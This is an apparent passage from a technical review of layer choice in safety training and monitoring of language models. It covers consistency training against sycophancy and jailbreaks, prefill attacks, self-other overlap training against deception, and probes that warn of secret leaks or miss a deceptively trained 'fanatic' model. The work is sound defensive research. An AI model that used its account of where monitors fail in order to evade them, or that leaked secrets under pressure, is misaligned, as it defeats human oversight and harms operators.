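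This explanation requires the model's choice to depend on more than its first answer token. If the model replied with a single letter, patching layer 20 at every position would work exactly as well as patching all layers. Another possible explanation is that the patch covered only some prompt positions. The paper's text describes patching all of them, but the caption of its illustration describes patching only the tokens that both prompts end with. If the caption is right, attention in layer 21 could retrieve the remark from an earlier, unpatched position before the answer starts. Comparing first-token predictions under the layer-20 and all-layer patches would distinguish the two explanations.

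### Similar results on sycophancy, different results on jailbreaks

Irpan and colleagues then trained five models with each loss, updating only the attention weights. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the suggested wrong answer.

| Model | Before training | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 64.0 | 61.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 |
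| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 80.1 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 |

The two losses did about equally well. But for Gemma 2 2B, training on all layers reached only 64%, about the same as patching one layer and far below the 86% from patching all layers. Training reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it, and the loss covers only the shared ending of the prompts.

BCT prevented more jailbreaks than ACT. Averaged over two tests, 57.5% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against the original Gemini 2.5 Flash, 38.1% after ACT and 5.7% after BCT. However, the model answered only 75.5% of harmless requests that look harmful after BCT, compared with 88.3% after ACT and 93.8% before training. Using both losses together gave nearly the same result as BCT alone, possibly because ACT's weight was only 0.0001 and BCT's gradient was much larger than ACT's.

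Part of the gap between ACT and BCT probably comes from the training data. Irpan and colleagues kept only pairs where the model refused the clean request and answered the wrapped one, so every BCT target was a refusal, while ACT doesn't train on responses at all. Some jailbreaks also add text at the end of the prompt, which can leave almost no shared ending for ACT to match. The gap also varies between models. On a set of clearly harmful requests, the attack success rate against Gemma 2 27B fell from 71.3% to 13.5% with ACT and to 3.5% with BCT. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tested both losses on five reasoning models and found ACT competitive with other training-based defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads.

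Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses while training Gemma 3 4B. BCT increased the distance between the activations on the two prompts, and ACT barely reduced the BCT loss. A model can thus learn to give the clean answer to a wrapped prompt while its activations move further from those on the clean prompt. A perfect ACT match would make the prediction of the first answer token the same for both prompts, but the BCT loss covers every token of the answer.

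Irpan and colleagues also tried updating only the weights in the second half of Gemma 2 2B. The model then avoided sycophancy on 60.0% of questions instead of 64.0%, while its accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions was 60.0% instead of 58.6%. They take the lower combined score as a sign that sycophancy does not arise only in later layers. The difference is small, though, and because the test restricted which weights could change, it does not establish which layers the loss needs to cover.

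### Matching attention patterns or MLP activations

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared BCT and ACT with two new methods. Attention consistency training (AttCT) matches attention weights, or how much each token draws on each earlier one, across the two prompts. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) matches the vectors between the two matrices of each MLP by minimizing one minus their cosine similarity. Both new methods train only low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small matrices added to the attention layers' frozen parameters. The MLPs stay fixed, so training can change their activations only by changing what attention sends them.

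Sycophancy is measured here as the rate at which a model picks the suggested answer minus the rate at which it picks the same answer without the suggestion. The table gives the share of this bias that remained after training, averaged over five models.

| Method | What it matches | Held-out sycophancy test | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | Answer tokens | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| ACT | Residual stream | 0.04 | 0.03 |
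| MLPCT | MLP activations | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| AttCT | Attention weights | 0.02 | 0.09 |

All three internal targets removed most of the bias, while BCT removed little. But BCT did much better in Irpan and colleagues' 2025 experiments, where it cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemma 3 27B on the harmful-request test from 76.4% to 11.0%. Gautam and colleagues measured 49% before training and 51% after. Gautam and colleagues trained small adapters, whereas Irpan and colleagues updated the attention weights directly and tuned the learning rate for each method. BCT's poor results in the table may reflect weak training more than a weakness of output losses.

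The new targets were less reliable against jailbreaks. On the same test, AttCT reduced the jailbreak success rate from 49% to 24% for Gemma 3 27B but raised it from 6% to 27% for Qwen3-4B, which had refused almost everything before.

ACT, AttCT and MLPCT also changed the model in similar ways. Gautam and colleagues averaged the shift in activations that each method caused in Gemma 3 4B. At layer 13, the three methods' shifts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.75 in the attention output and 0.79 in the MLP output. BCT's shift was unrelated to theirs at that layer and pointed partly the opposite way at layer 28. The similarity among the three internal methods isn't surprising, since attention weights and MLP activations are both computed from the residual stream.

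### How many layers the loss needs to cover

Gautam and colleagues varied which layers the loss covered while keeping adapters throughout the network. With MLPCT, the bias of Gemma 3 4B fell from 0.532 to 0.070 when the loss covered all layers, 0.092 for the last half and 0.108 for the last quarter. With AttCT, it fell from 0.517 to 0.005, 0.010 and less than 0.001 for the same three settings.

A loss on the last quarter of the network therefore had most of the effect of a loss on every layer. Its gradient still reaches the adapters in all the earlier layers, and the easiest way to make late activations match may be to stop attention in those layers from picking up the misleading remark.

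The choice of distance had a larger effect in MLPCT. Mean squared error on vectors scaled to length 1 left a bias of 0.358, compared with 0.070 for the cosine distance. Gautam and colleagues blame the rescaling for discarding information about magnitude, but the cosine discards it as well. For any two vectors $a$ and $b$,

$$\left\lVert \frac{a}{\lVert a\rVert} - \frac{b}{\lVert b\rVert}\right\rVert^2 = 2\big(1-\cos(a,b)\big)$$

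so the two losses differ only by a constant factor. Averaging over thousands of coordinates makes the squared error thousands of times smaller, perhaps small enough for numerical details of the optimiser to matter. The poor result may then reflect the scale of the loss, as with RMU's target length.

None of these runs applied the loss at a single layer. The nearest test is another patching experiment, in which Gautam and colleagues copied activations from a consistency-trained Gemma 3 4B into the original model. They used questions that the trained model answered correctly but the original model got wrong by giving the suggested answer. Copying one vector, at layer 26 of 34 and the last token of the prompt, corrected the original model's answer on 78% of these questions.

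That is a better result than Irpan and colleagues got from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, but the measurement was also easier. Gautam and colleagues read the scores of the answer letters directly after the prompt, before any answer tokens could attend to unpatched layers. The last token's vector at layer 26 may also already contain the model's choice, in which case copying it mostly copies the answer. Patches at early layers had little effect.

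### Text inserted after the prompt

In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "Sure, here is", and lets the model continue. Activation matching cannot work here in its usual form. Attention only looks backward, so text inserted after a prompt of $n$ tokens changes nothing at the prompt's own positions:

$$h_{\ell,t}(\text{prompt} + \text{prefill}) = h_{\ell,t}(\text{prompt}) \qquad \text{for } t \le n$$

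Before training begins, the ACT, AttCT and MLPCT losses on the shared prompt are zero at every layer. Their gradients are also zero, so applying the losses to more layers does not help.

For the output loss, Gautam and colleagues trained the model's prediction after every inserted token towards its prediction for the first answer token after the clean prompt. If the model would normally start a refusal with "I", it learns to give "I" a high probability even after "Sure, here is". They also trained the model on a small number of ordinary refusals.

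Before training, the inserted text raised compliance with harmful requests by 52 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and by 36 in Gemma 3 27B. After BCT, it didn't raise compliance in either model. The increases were 46 and 36 points after AttCT, and 50 and 80 after ACT. The ACT results are hard to reconcile with a loss that provides no gradient. Llama's MMLU accuracy also fell from 59.4% to 50.6% after ACT, so something in that training changed the weights, but Gautam and colleagues don't identify what.

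BCT's advantage here comes from the token positions it covers and may have little to do with depth. An activation loss could use the same approach, pulling the layer-20 vector after each inserted token towards the layer-20 vector at the end of the clean prompt, which would give the loss a gradient. Whether this would also teach the model to refuse is an open question.

Activation methods do have something to match when the added text comes before the question. Gautam and colleagues put harmless-looking biographical facts about figures such as Hitler in front of a question, which often led Gemma 2 27B to adopt the person's identity. With 32 facts about a harmful figure, it did so 93% of the time. Training with ACT cut this to 39%, AttCT to 49%, and both MLPCT and BCT to 0%. But when the facts described harmless people such as Marie Curie, MLPCT lowered a judge's rating of how well aligned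 the answers were from 90 to 60 out of 100, while BCT raised it to 100.

### Conversations where activation matching backfires

Activation matching did worst at preventing the increasingly distressed replies that Gemma 3 27B produces when a user rejects every answer. Gautam and colleagues had the model answer open-ended requests and maths puzzles while a simulated user rejected each reply for 20 turns. A second model scored the replies for distress from 0 to 10. The middle columns give the percentage of replies at turn 20 that scored 5 or more.

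| Training | Open-ended requests | Maths puzzles | Average score, maths puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4 | 89.3 | 4.50 |
| Ordinary instructions | 78.4 | 46.7 | 3.20 |
| BCT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.54 |
| ACT | 89.6 | 86.7 | 5.31 |
| AttCT | 84.8 | 90.7 | 6.11 |
| MLPCT | 88.8 | 94.7 | 5.87 |

All three internal methods made the replies to open-ended requests more distressed. Training on ordinary instructions did too, so fine-tuning in general may account for part of the increase. On the maths puzzles, ACT hardly changed the share of highly distressed replies, but every internal method raised the average distress score.

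Gautam and colleagues offer two reasons, neither of which they tested. The first is that most of the tokens covered by the loss have no counterpart in the clean prompt. The clean prompt is only the original question, whereas the wrapped one is a long conversation, and the loss covered about 600 tokens of it, comprising the question, the model's latest answer and the rejection of that answer. The second is that matching every coordinate equally dilutes the few directions that carry distress. The first reason is more convincing, because ACT worked on sycophancy despite weighting coordinates equally.

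In a summary of the work, Gautam and colleagues recommend activation methods when each token of the wrapped prompt has a clean counterpart, and output methods when the problem develops over the response. This advice fits their results, but the two kinds of method differ both in depth and in which tokens they cover, so it does not separate the effect of depth from that of token coverage.

### Self-other overlap at a chosen layer

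Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, did train with a paired-prompt loss at one layer. Their aim was to reduce deception by making a model represent itself and others more alike. One prompt of each pair concerns the model ("You intend to steal" an item, and are to recommend a room "to yourself"), and the other replaces the model with a burglar called Bob. The loss is the mean squared difference

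$$L_{\text{SOO}} = \frac{1}{d}\,\lVert A_{\text{self}} - A_{\text{other}}\rVert^2$$

where $A_{\text{self}}$ and $A_{\text{other}}$ are the outputs of the attention part of one layer on the two prompts, and $d$ is the number of values compared. They used layer 19 in Mistral-7B, layer 20 in Gemma-2-27B and layer 57 in CalmeRys-78B, and trained LoRA adapters on the attention weights.

In the test scenario, the model's goal is to steal an expensive object. Bob wants the same object and asks which room it is in. An answer that names the room with the cheap object counts as deceptive. The table gives the percentage of deceptive answers, averaged over five training runs for the fine-tuned models.

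| Model | Before training | With a request to be honest | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6 | 73.2 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 100 | 9.4 |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100 | 100 | 2.7 |

Performance on a general conversation test stayed about the same in Mistral and fell by about 5% in the two larger models. In a differently worded scenario about a treasure hunt, deception dropped from about 100% to 0% in the larger models but stayed at 99.7% in Mistral.

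These effects are large for a loss at one layer, but they may have a simpler explanation than honesty. A model that learned to name the room with the valuable object, whoever asks, would score just as well. In one reply after training, Mistral named the right room and then described the cheap object in the other room as a decoy to mislead people. Training on pairs of unrelated prompts at the same layer would help show how much the content of the pairs matters.

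As with a one-layer version of ACT, no other loss trained the later layers, so the adapters after layer 19 received no gradient. Adapters normally start with no effect on the model, so Mistral's later layers should compute the same function as before training. They could still distinguish "you" from "Bob", because the loss matches only what attention adds at layer 19 and the residual connection can carry the difference past that layer's attention.

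Carauleanu and colleagues tested whether the trained models still distinguished themselves from others in their behaviour. They gave each model a story in which it and Bob had each seen the same kind of object in a different room, then asked where Bob thinks the object is. After training, Mistral and Gemma answered correctly every time, and CalmeRys 95.2% of the time. The models could evidently still tell themselves from Bob when a question required it. It is unclear from this result whether later layers restored the distinction or training never removed it on prompts of this kind.

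They also measured the distance between the self and other activations outside the chosen layer, but only as an average over all layers. The MLP average fell from 0.107 to 0.078 in Mistral and from 0.593 to 0.315 in CalmeRys. In Gemma it stayed at 0.527, although deception had fallen by 90 percentage points. The average over Gemma's attention layers, which include the layer used in the loss, fell from 11 to 7.7.

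An average of this kind could hide a distance that shrinks at layer 19 and grows back by layer 25. To check for this, a researcher would have to plot the distance at each later layer before and after training, and fit a probe at each of those layers to tell the two prompts apart.

In an earlier version of the experiment, Carauleanu and colleagues applied the loss to Mistral's output scores instead of a hidden layer. Deception fell from 95.2% to 15.9%, and the average internal distance fell from 0.107 to 0.048, a larger drop than with the loss at layer 19. BCT also acts on the output, but it pushed activations apart in Gemma 3 4B. The results may differ because BCT trains on the tokens of one chosen answer, while Carauleanu and colleagues' loss compares the model's full predictions on the two prompts.

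## A layer where information can be read is not always a layer where it is used

Developers often place a constraint or a monitor at the layer where a probe is most accurate. They reason that if a probe can predict a property from the activations at layer 20, those activations hold information about it. They also assume that later layers use that information to produce the answer, so controlling layer 20 controls the behaviour.

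A probe's success at a layer does not establish that the network uses the information there. The probe may score well just by learning how common each answer is. The activations may hold information that later layers do not use, as with the information about where phrases begin that Elazar and colleagues erased from BERT. And the layer where content is easiest to read may have added almost none of it. It is also a mistake to conclude that a layer holds nothing because the tool for reading it is built for different coordinates.

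### Reading a layer in the wrong coordinates

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*, after noticing that the middle layers of GPT-2 often gave sensible guesses at the next word. If $F_k$ is what layer $k$ adds to the residual stream, the model's scores for the next token are

$$W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k>\ell} F_k\Big)$$

where norm is the final rescaling step. The logit lens leaves out the sum. It therefore assumes that the later layers add little on average, and that layer $\ell$ arranges its content as the last layer does.

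Suppose the first coordinate of a vector is the score for "Paris" and the second is the score for "Rome". The final vector (3, 1) predicts "Paris". If layer 10 stores the same content rotated by 90 degrees, as (−1, 3), the logit lens shows "Rome" at that layer, although no information is lost.

The 2020 post already pointed out that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer, and the lens would fail even though no information was lost. It suggested that GPT-2 might not do this because residual connections make it easy to leave a vector unchanged and weight decay favours many small changes over a few large ones.

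The logit lens works less well on some other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that its top prediction in BLOOM and OPT-125M was often the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens consistently favoured some tokens, so its average prediction differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the same measure gives a difference of 0.0068 bits between the final predictions of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters.

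Their tuned lens adds a learned correction at each layer and keeps the model frozen:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ approximates the average contribution of the later layers, and the matrix $A_\ell$ converts between coordinates. In the example, the matrix would turn (–1, 3) back into (3, 1). Training fits both to the model's final prediction rather than to the true next token, so learning facts that the model's output does not reflect does not improve the fit.

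Belrose and colleagues tested whether the model uses the information the lens reads. They searched for the directions whose removal changed the lens's prediction most, then removed the same directions from the model's activations. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the effects on the lens's prediction and on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model.

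That supports inferring use from readability at one late layer, but a different experiment shows that the inference can fail. Belrose and colleagues gave models prompts that began with examples with wrong answers. In BLOOM-560M and two GPT-Neo models, the lens's predictions were most accurate at an early layer and had fallen to chance by the output. Someone reading the early layer would have found right answers that the model did not give.

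A lens fitted to the output can also rely on a part of the activations that the later layers don't use. Suppose two coordinates, $a$ and $b$, are always equal in ordinary text, but the later layers and the output matrix use only $a$. A regression can predict the output equally well from either, so the fitted lens may depend on $b$. If it does, editing $b$ alone would change the lens's prediction but not the model's output.

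Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced a lens that avoids this by using derivatives. The Jacobian lens replaces $A_\ell$ with

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

averaged over prompts, positions $t$, and the same or later positions $t'$. Changing $b$ does not affect the scores, so this lens gives it no weight. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, makes a related point: a regression picks up associated concepts that the later layers have yet to compute. The reviewer reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, but expects the lens to miss some concepts and to show others that are not there. Averaging alone guarantees some misses, since a direction that raises a token's score in half of all contexts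 and lowers it equally in the other half averages to zero.

### Where the logit lens predicts steering

For single-word answers, the plain logit lens is a good guide to where an edit will work. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, used prompts with a one-token answer, such as "Paris is the capital of". The main measure, $A_{\text{lin}}(\ell)$, is the share of prompts for which the logit lens at layer $\ell$ ranks the right answer first. Billa calls this measure and two supporting ones the Linear Accessibility Profile.

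The steering vector was the difference in means between prompts with a chosen answer and all other prompts. Billa added it to prompts with a different answer and measured how much the probability of the chosen answer rose.

Across 24 concept families, each with two possible answers such as "Europe" and "Asia", the peak of $A_{\text{lin}}$ predicted the largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Within a family, it also predicted at which layers steering would work, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.92. When Billa steered Gemma-2-2B from London towards Paris at layer 13, in the middle of the network, the completions did not change. Steering at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in Paris.

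A second measure comes from a small nonlinear network that adjusts the activation before the output matrix reads it. Comparing it with the logit lens gives three regimes:

| Nonlinear reader | Logit lens | Expected result of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Finds little | Finds little | No method works, because the layer does not yet hold the concept |
| Finds the answer | Finds little | A difference in means fails, but other methods may work |
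| Finds the answer | Finds the answer | A difference in means works |

Arithmetic in Gemma-2-2B moves from the middle row of the table to the last row between layers 18 and 23. At layer 18, the nonlinear reader is right on 88% of prompts and the logit lens on none. At layer 23, where steering works best, the nonlinear reader is right on 89% and the logit lens on 69%.

The tuned lens reads information from layers better than the logit lens, but it was usually worse for choosing which layer to steer. In four of five broader families, steering at the layer with the best logit-lens reading produced at least 99.7% of the largest possible effect. In those same families, steering at the layer with the best tuned-lens reading produced 88%, 47%, 8% and –2%. The tuned lens did better only on geography. Billa attributes this to the model's own output stage, which must decode the steering vector without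 the tuned lens's learned correction.

Trained probes were also a poor guide to which layer to steer, though less so for arithmetic. A logistic regression probe classified prompts with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including early ones where steering had no effect. For sequences such as the months, steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the probability of the chosen answer by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. For arithmetic, the corresponding increases were 0.113 and 0.130.

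The 93% may be less impressive than it looks. In the sequence family, only 10 prompts had the chosen answer, "November", and 423 did not. If the probe had to separate those two groups, always guessing "not November" would score 97.7%.

The high correlations should also be discounted somewhat. Many concepts had an $A_{\text{lin}}$ near zero and no steering effect, which raises the correlation. Among families whose peak exceeded 0.1, it fell to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B but stayed at 0.84 or higher in the other three models. $A_{\text{lin}}$ and the steering effect also both rise with depth. After Billa controlled for layer number in Gemma-2-2B, the correlation pooled over the five broader families was 0.51.

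The test is also partly circular, because the logit lens measures whether an activation favours a token in the output matrix, and the experiment scored steering by the probability of that token. The results therefore show that this kind of readability tracks one kind of use, which is directly influencing the next word. They do not show that early layers cannot be steered, since Sinii and colleagues' trained vectors worked about as well at layer 3 as at layer 20.

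### Storing content and contributing to the output

An experiment on sound generation distinguishes more sharply between layers where information can be read and layers where it is used. In *AG-REPA*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a 24-layer transformer to generate speech and other sounds. At each step from noise to finished sound, the model predicts a velocity, the direction and speed of the move. The researchers wanted to know which layers to align with a pretrained "teacher" network, as REPA does for images.

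Their storage measure, LASP, is the similarity between a layer and the teacher:

$$\text{LASP}_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(P(\bar h_\ell),\, T(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $\bar h_\ell$ is the layer's average activation over time, $T(x)$ is the teacher's vector for the same sound, and $P$ is a learned projection shared by all layers. The teachers were Whisper, which recognises speech, and BEATs, which classifies sounds.

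Their contribution measure, FoG-A, skips one layer and records the relative change in the predicted velocity:

$$\text{FoG-A}_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert v^{\setminus\ell} - v\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}\right]$$

A score of 0.19 means that skipping the layer changes the velocity by 19% of its length.

In the version of the model that Zhang and colleagues used for their main comparison, similarity to Whisper peaked at layers 22 to 24 and similarity to BEATs at layers 13 to 15. But the three layers that contributed most were 1, 2 and 7, for both speech and general audio. The table shows the results of aligning different layers with the teachers. The scores are Fréchet audio distances, the audio counterpart of FID, so lower is better.

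| Layers aligned | Reason for the choice | Speech | General audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.84 | 3.45 |
| 5, 14, 19 | Random | 1.75 | 3.32 |
| 22, 23, 24 | Highest LASP | 1.68 | 3.21 |
| 8 | Best of three single layers | 1.58 | 3.05 |
| 1, 2, 3 | Earliest | 1.36 | 2.68 |
| 1, 2, 4 | Largest gradients | 1.35 | 2.71 |
| 1, 2, 7 | Highest FoG-A | 1.29 | 2.56 |

Aligning the layers most like the teacher was only slightly better than aligning random ones. Aligning the layers with the largest contributions cut the speech score by 30%.

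Aligning just the first three layers gives most of that gain, so the table alone can't show whether a layer's contribution or its early position matters. Tests on three other speech generators help separate the two. In F5-TTS, aligning the first three layers improved the score from 1.45 to 1.34, while measuring each layer's contribution in that model and aligning the layers that contributed most improved it to 1.15. The other two generators showed the same ordering.

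The gap between storage and contribution also reflects a difference in what the two measures cover. LASP reads everything in the residual stream at a layer, including what earlier layers put there, while FoG-A removes only what that one layer adds. Suppose layer 3 writes a value of 10 and layer 22 adds 0.1. A probe at layer 22 reads 10.1, but skipping the layer changes the value by only 1%. Erasing the value from the stream at layer 22 would remove all of it. The later layers may therefore use information already in the stream even if their FoG-A scores are low, and a constraint on the whole residual stream at layer 22 could still have a large effect.

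Both measures can also underrate a layer. Self-repair can make a layer's contribution look small. The shared projection in LASP was trained at the network's input, so a layer that holds the teacher's content in other coordinates may score low, as it would under the logit lens. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that all deep layers are inactive, and in another version of their model, layer 21 had the second-largest contribution for general audio.

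### Forcing every layer to be readable

A developer who wants readable layers could train for them. Some researchers already train intermediate layers to predict the final answer, so that a model can stop early on easy inputs. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) examines what such training does inside a 12-layer language model with 125 million parameters.

Without any penalty, the logit lens found the model's final answer late, at layer 9 on average. In 39% of cases the answer came first only at the last layer. Oskin then trained models with the penalty

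$$\frac{\alpha}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{final}}\,\Vert\, p_\ell\big)$$

where $p_\ell$ is the logit lens's prediction at layer $\ell$, $p_{\text{final}}$ is the model's own prediction, held fixed as a target, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart they are. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 10 brought the middle layers steadily closer to the answer, and the model got steadily worse. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, dropped from 27.1% without the penalty to 14.2% at the strongest setting. Perplexity rose from 19 to 28.

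A second penalty seemed to avoid the drop in performance. It requires only that each layer's scores point in the same direction as the final scores, not that the probabilities match. Six of fifteen attempts produced usable models, which averaged 25.8% on LAMBADA and a perplexity of 19.5, within the range of ordinary models.

The penalised models produced their answers from two large contributions that nearly cancelled. Oskin split the predicted token's score into the contributions from each layer. In ordinary models, the feed-forward parts contributed about +255 in total and attention almost nothing. In the penalised models, the feed-forward parts contributed +9,103 and attention –8,113. The final rescaling step brought the remainder back to a normal size.

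Oskin's explanation is that attention averages vectors from different positions, so it would blur together any next-word predictions those vectors already contained. In ordinary models, attention writes in directions almost at right angles to those the output matrix reads, which keeps its output separate from the predictions.

To test this, Oskin rotated the vectors that attention averages by 10 degrees towards the output directions. This raised the loss 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. When each position kept its own rotated vector, without averaging, the two rotations did about equal damage. This is good evidence that averaging causes the extra damage, though the explanation for why the model is arranged this way remains an inference.

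The second penalty also narrowed the representation. Oskin measured the effective number of dimensions as

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the main directions of the activations. Two equal variances give 2, and variances of 9 and 1 give about 1.2. In the first seven layers, the figure fell from about 25 to 14. None of the three quality measures registered this, so a developer who checked only them and the logit lens would have thought the training harmless.

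These results come from one small architecture trained on one corpus, and even without a penalty, only five of nine training attempts produced a usable model. Larger models may have enough spare capacity to make their layers readable with less disruption.

### What a probe missed about recipes

In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) compared using a probe to find out what a model will do with simply asking it. Agarwal fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar, then trained probes to predict, before the model began writing, which of the five ingredients a recipe would omit. The probes read the last token of the prompt at four of the 32 layers, and Agarwal tested them on 100 new dishes.

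| Method | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| Layer 16 | 79.4% | 82.6% |
| Layer 24 | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Layer 32 | 68.4% | 78.4% |

Guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient gives 77.4% accuracy without using the activations. The best probe therefore added 6.4 percentage points, and both probes at layer 8 added nothing. When Agarwal asked the model which ingredients it would personally use, its reply predicted its recipes with 87.8% accuracy.

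The lead over the best probe is 20 of 500 decisions in a single run, so its exact size is unreliable. The probe also read only one vector, while the model could run all its layers again for every word of its reply and attend to the whole prompt each time. Some of what decides a recipe may be at other token positions, so reading more of them could narrow the gap. But some may not exist until the model has started to write, and a probe on the prompt cannot detect that.

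It is also doubtful that the probes were detecting the constraint. A recipe can lack soy sauce because training suppressed it or because the dish never called for it, and a probe can predict the second case from the dish's name. The whole gain came from soy sauce and sugar, the two ingredients whose relevance Agarwal thinks varies most between dishes.

Garlic was missing from only 19% of the recipes in the probe test, yet the fine-tuned models left out all five ingredients about 90% of the time. The labels are very unlikely to have come from a model that followed the rule that well, so the probes may mostly have learned which dishes contain which ingredients.

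Asking a model what rule it follows can also fail, because a model can follow a rule that it doesn't state when asked. When Agarwal asked the fine-tuned models to list the ingredients they would avoid, the models named on average fewer than 0.2 of the five, down from 0.48 before training.

To test whether a probe has located the rule itself, an experimenter needs a task where it is clear when the rule applies. Agarwal suggests writing code without a certain outdated function, since the task determines whether the function would be needed. The experimenter could then change what the probe reads at layer 24 and check whether the function reappears in the code.

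## Choosing the layer for a monitor

A safety monitor is often a probe that runs alongside the model and raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold. The probe leaves the activations unchanged, so later layers have no edit to undo. The choice of layer still matters because the probe can only detect what the network has computed by that layer, and further training may change what the activations there mean.

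### A decision formed after the monitored layer

Suppose a 30-layer agent has a password that its operator has told it never to share. A colleague asks for it in two conversations. In one of them, an earlier message described the exchange as a routine handover, and this leads the agent to share the password.

At the last token of the prompt, layer 10 holds $q = 1$, meaning that somebody is asking for the password. Whether there was a handover message, $r$, is still recorded only at the tokens of that message. Layer 20 brings $r$ to the last token and computes the decision

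$$d = \mathrm{ReLU}(q + r - 1)$$

| Conversation | Layer-10 probe reads $q$ | Layer-25 probe reads $d$ | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No handover message | 1 | 0 | Refuses |
| Handover message | 1 | 1 | Reveals the password |

The layer-10 probe gives the same score in both conversations. Moving it to layer 25 solves the problem. Giving it the layer-10 vectors at every token could also work, because together they determine the rest of the computation on the prompt. But the probe would have to learn how $q$ and $r$ combine to produce a leak, which the model has already computed by layer 25.

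The layer-10 probe may be able to detect $d$ once the model starts to write. If the refusal begins with "Sorry" and the leak with "Sure", that token becomes the next input, and the two cases differ from the first layer onward. Generated tokens are the only way for $d$ to reach layer 10, because attention in any layer reads what the previous layer produced at earlier positions. A result from layer 20 is therefore available to later tokens only from layer 21 upward. If both replies begin with "I", the probe can't distinguish them until the wording differs.

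A delay of one token hardly matters when the harmful answer is a page long, but it matters more when the first token is the action, such as a "yes" that approves a payment. Some outcomes aren't settled at any layer before the token is sampled. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 and the software samples from the model's probabilities, even a perfect probe on the prompt could predict only that probability, not which token will be picked.

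*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) tested how far ahead a probe can warn of this kind of leak. One agent pressed another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret, such as an access token. Before each of the second agent's outputs, a linear probe read the last token of that agent's input. In test conversations with Qwen3-32B, the probe caught 82% of the leaking outputs, at a threshold set to flag 5% of outputs in conversations where nobody asked for the secret. It was only modestly accurate at predicting a leak in the current or next round, and weak at predicting whether a conversation would ever end in one.

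Raghav also tested gpt-oss-20b, which writes private reasoning before it replies. The probe on the last input token reached an AUC of 0.82, and a probe on the reasoning tokens reached 0.91. AUC here is the chance that a random leaking output scores higher than a random non-leaking one from the same scenario and round. Some decisions may form while the model reasons, but the second probe also used many more tokens.

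These probes' scores may depend less on the activations than they appear to. For Qwen3-32B, the probe's AUC was 0.98, but a classifier trained only on the words of the latest message reached 0.96. The probe also flagged disclosures that the operator had permitted, so it detected upcoming disclosures more than rule violations.

### Too early and too late

A property that is easy to read in the middle of a network can become harder to read in the final layers, which also prepare the next token. The last layer is therefore not necessarily the safest choice for a monitor, even if late layers have computed more. Agarwal's linear probe on recipes, for example, was less accurate at the last layer than at any of the three earlier ones.

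*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) gives an example with Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers numbered from 0. The experiment used two versions of the model trained to be hostile in some situations, a "liar" that deceives and a "fanatic" that does not. The table gives the detection rates of a probe for deceptive intent.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
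| 11–16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 17–24 | 100% | 0% | 38% |
| 25–33 | 78% | 64% | 100% |

The late layers are useless here, because the probe flags the original model, which showed no hostility, more often than it flags the liar. A different threshold would not help much, because lower scores mean more deception on this probe, and the original model's average score there was –0.73, compared with –0.27 for the liar.

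The early layers may be better than their 0% result suggests. The liar averaged 3.72 there and the original model 5.79, so the scores differ in the right direction, and a threshold between the two averages might separate the models. Comparing layers at one fixed threshold partly measures how well that threshold suits each layer.

Even at the best layers, the deception probe missed the fanatic, and in the middle of the network the fanatic scored as more honest than the original model. The fanatic was hostile almost as often as the liar, but a deception probe is not suited to detecting hostility in a model that isn't deceiving anyone.

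### How developers pick the layer

Many developers train a probe at each of several layers and keep the one that scores best on held-out examples, but probes at many layers often score about the same.

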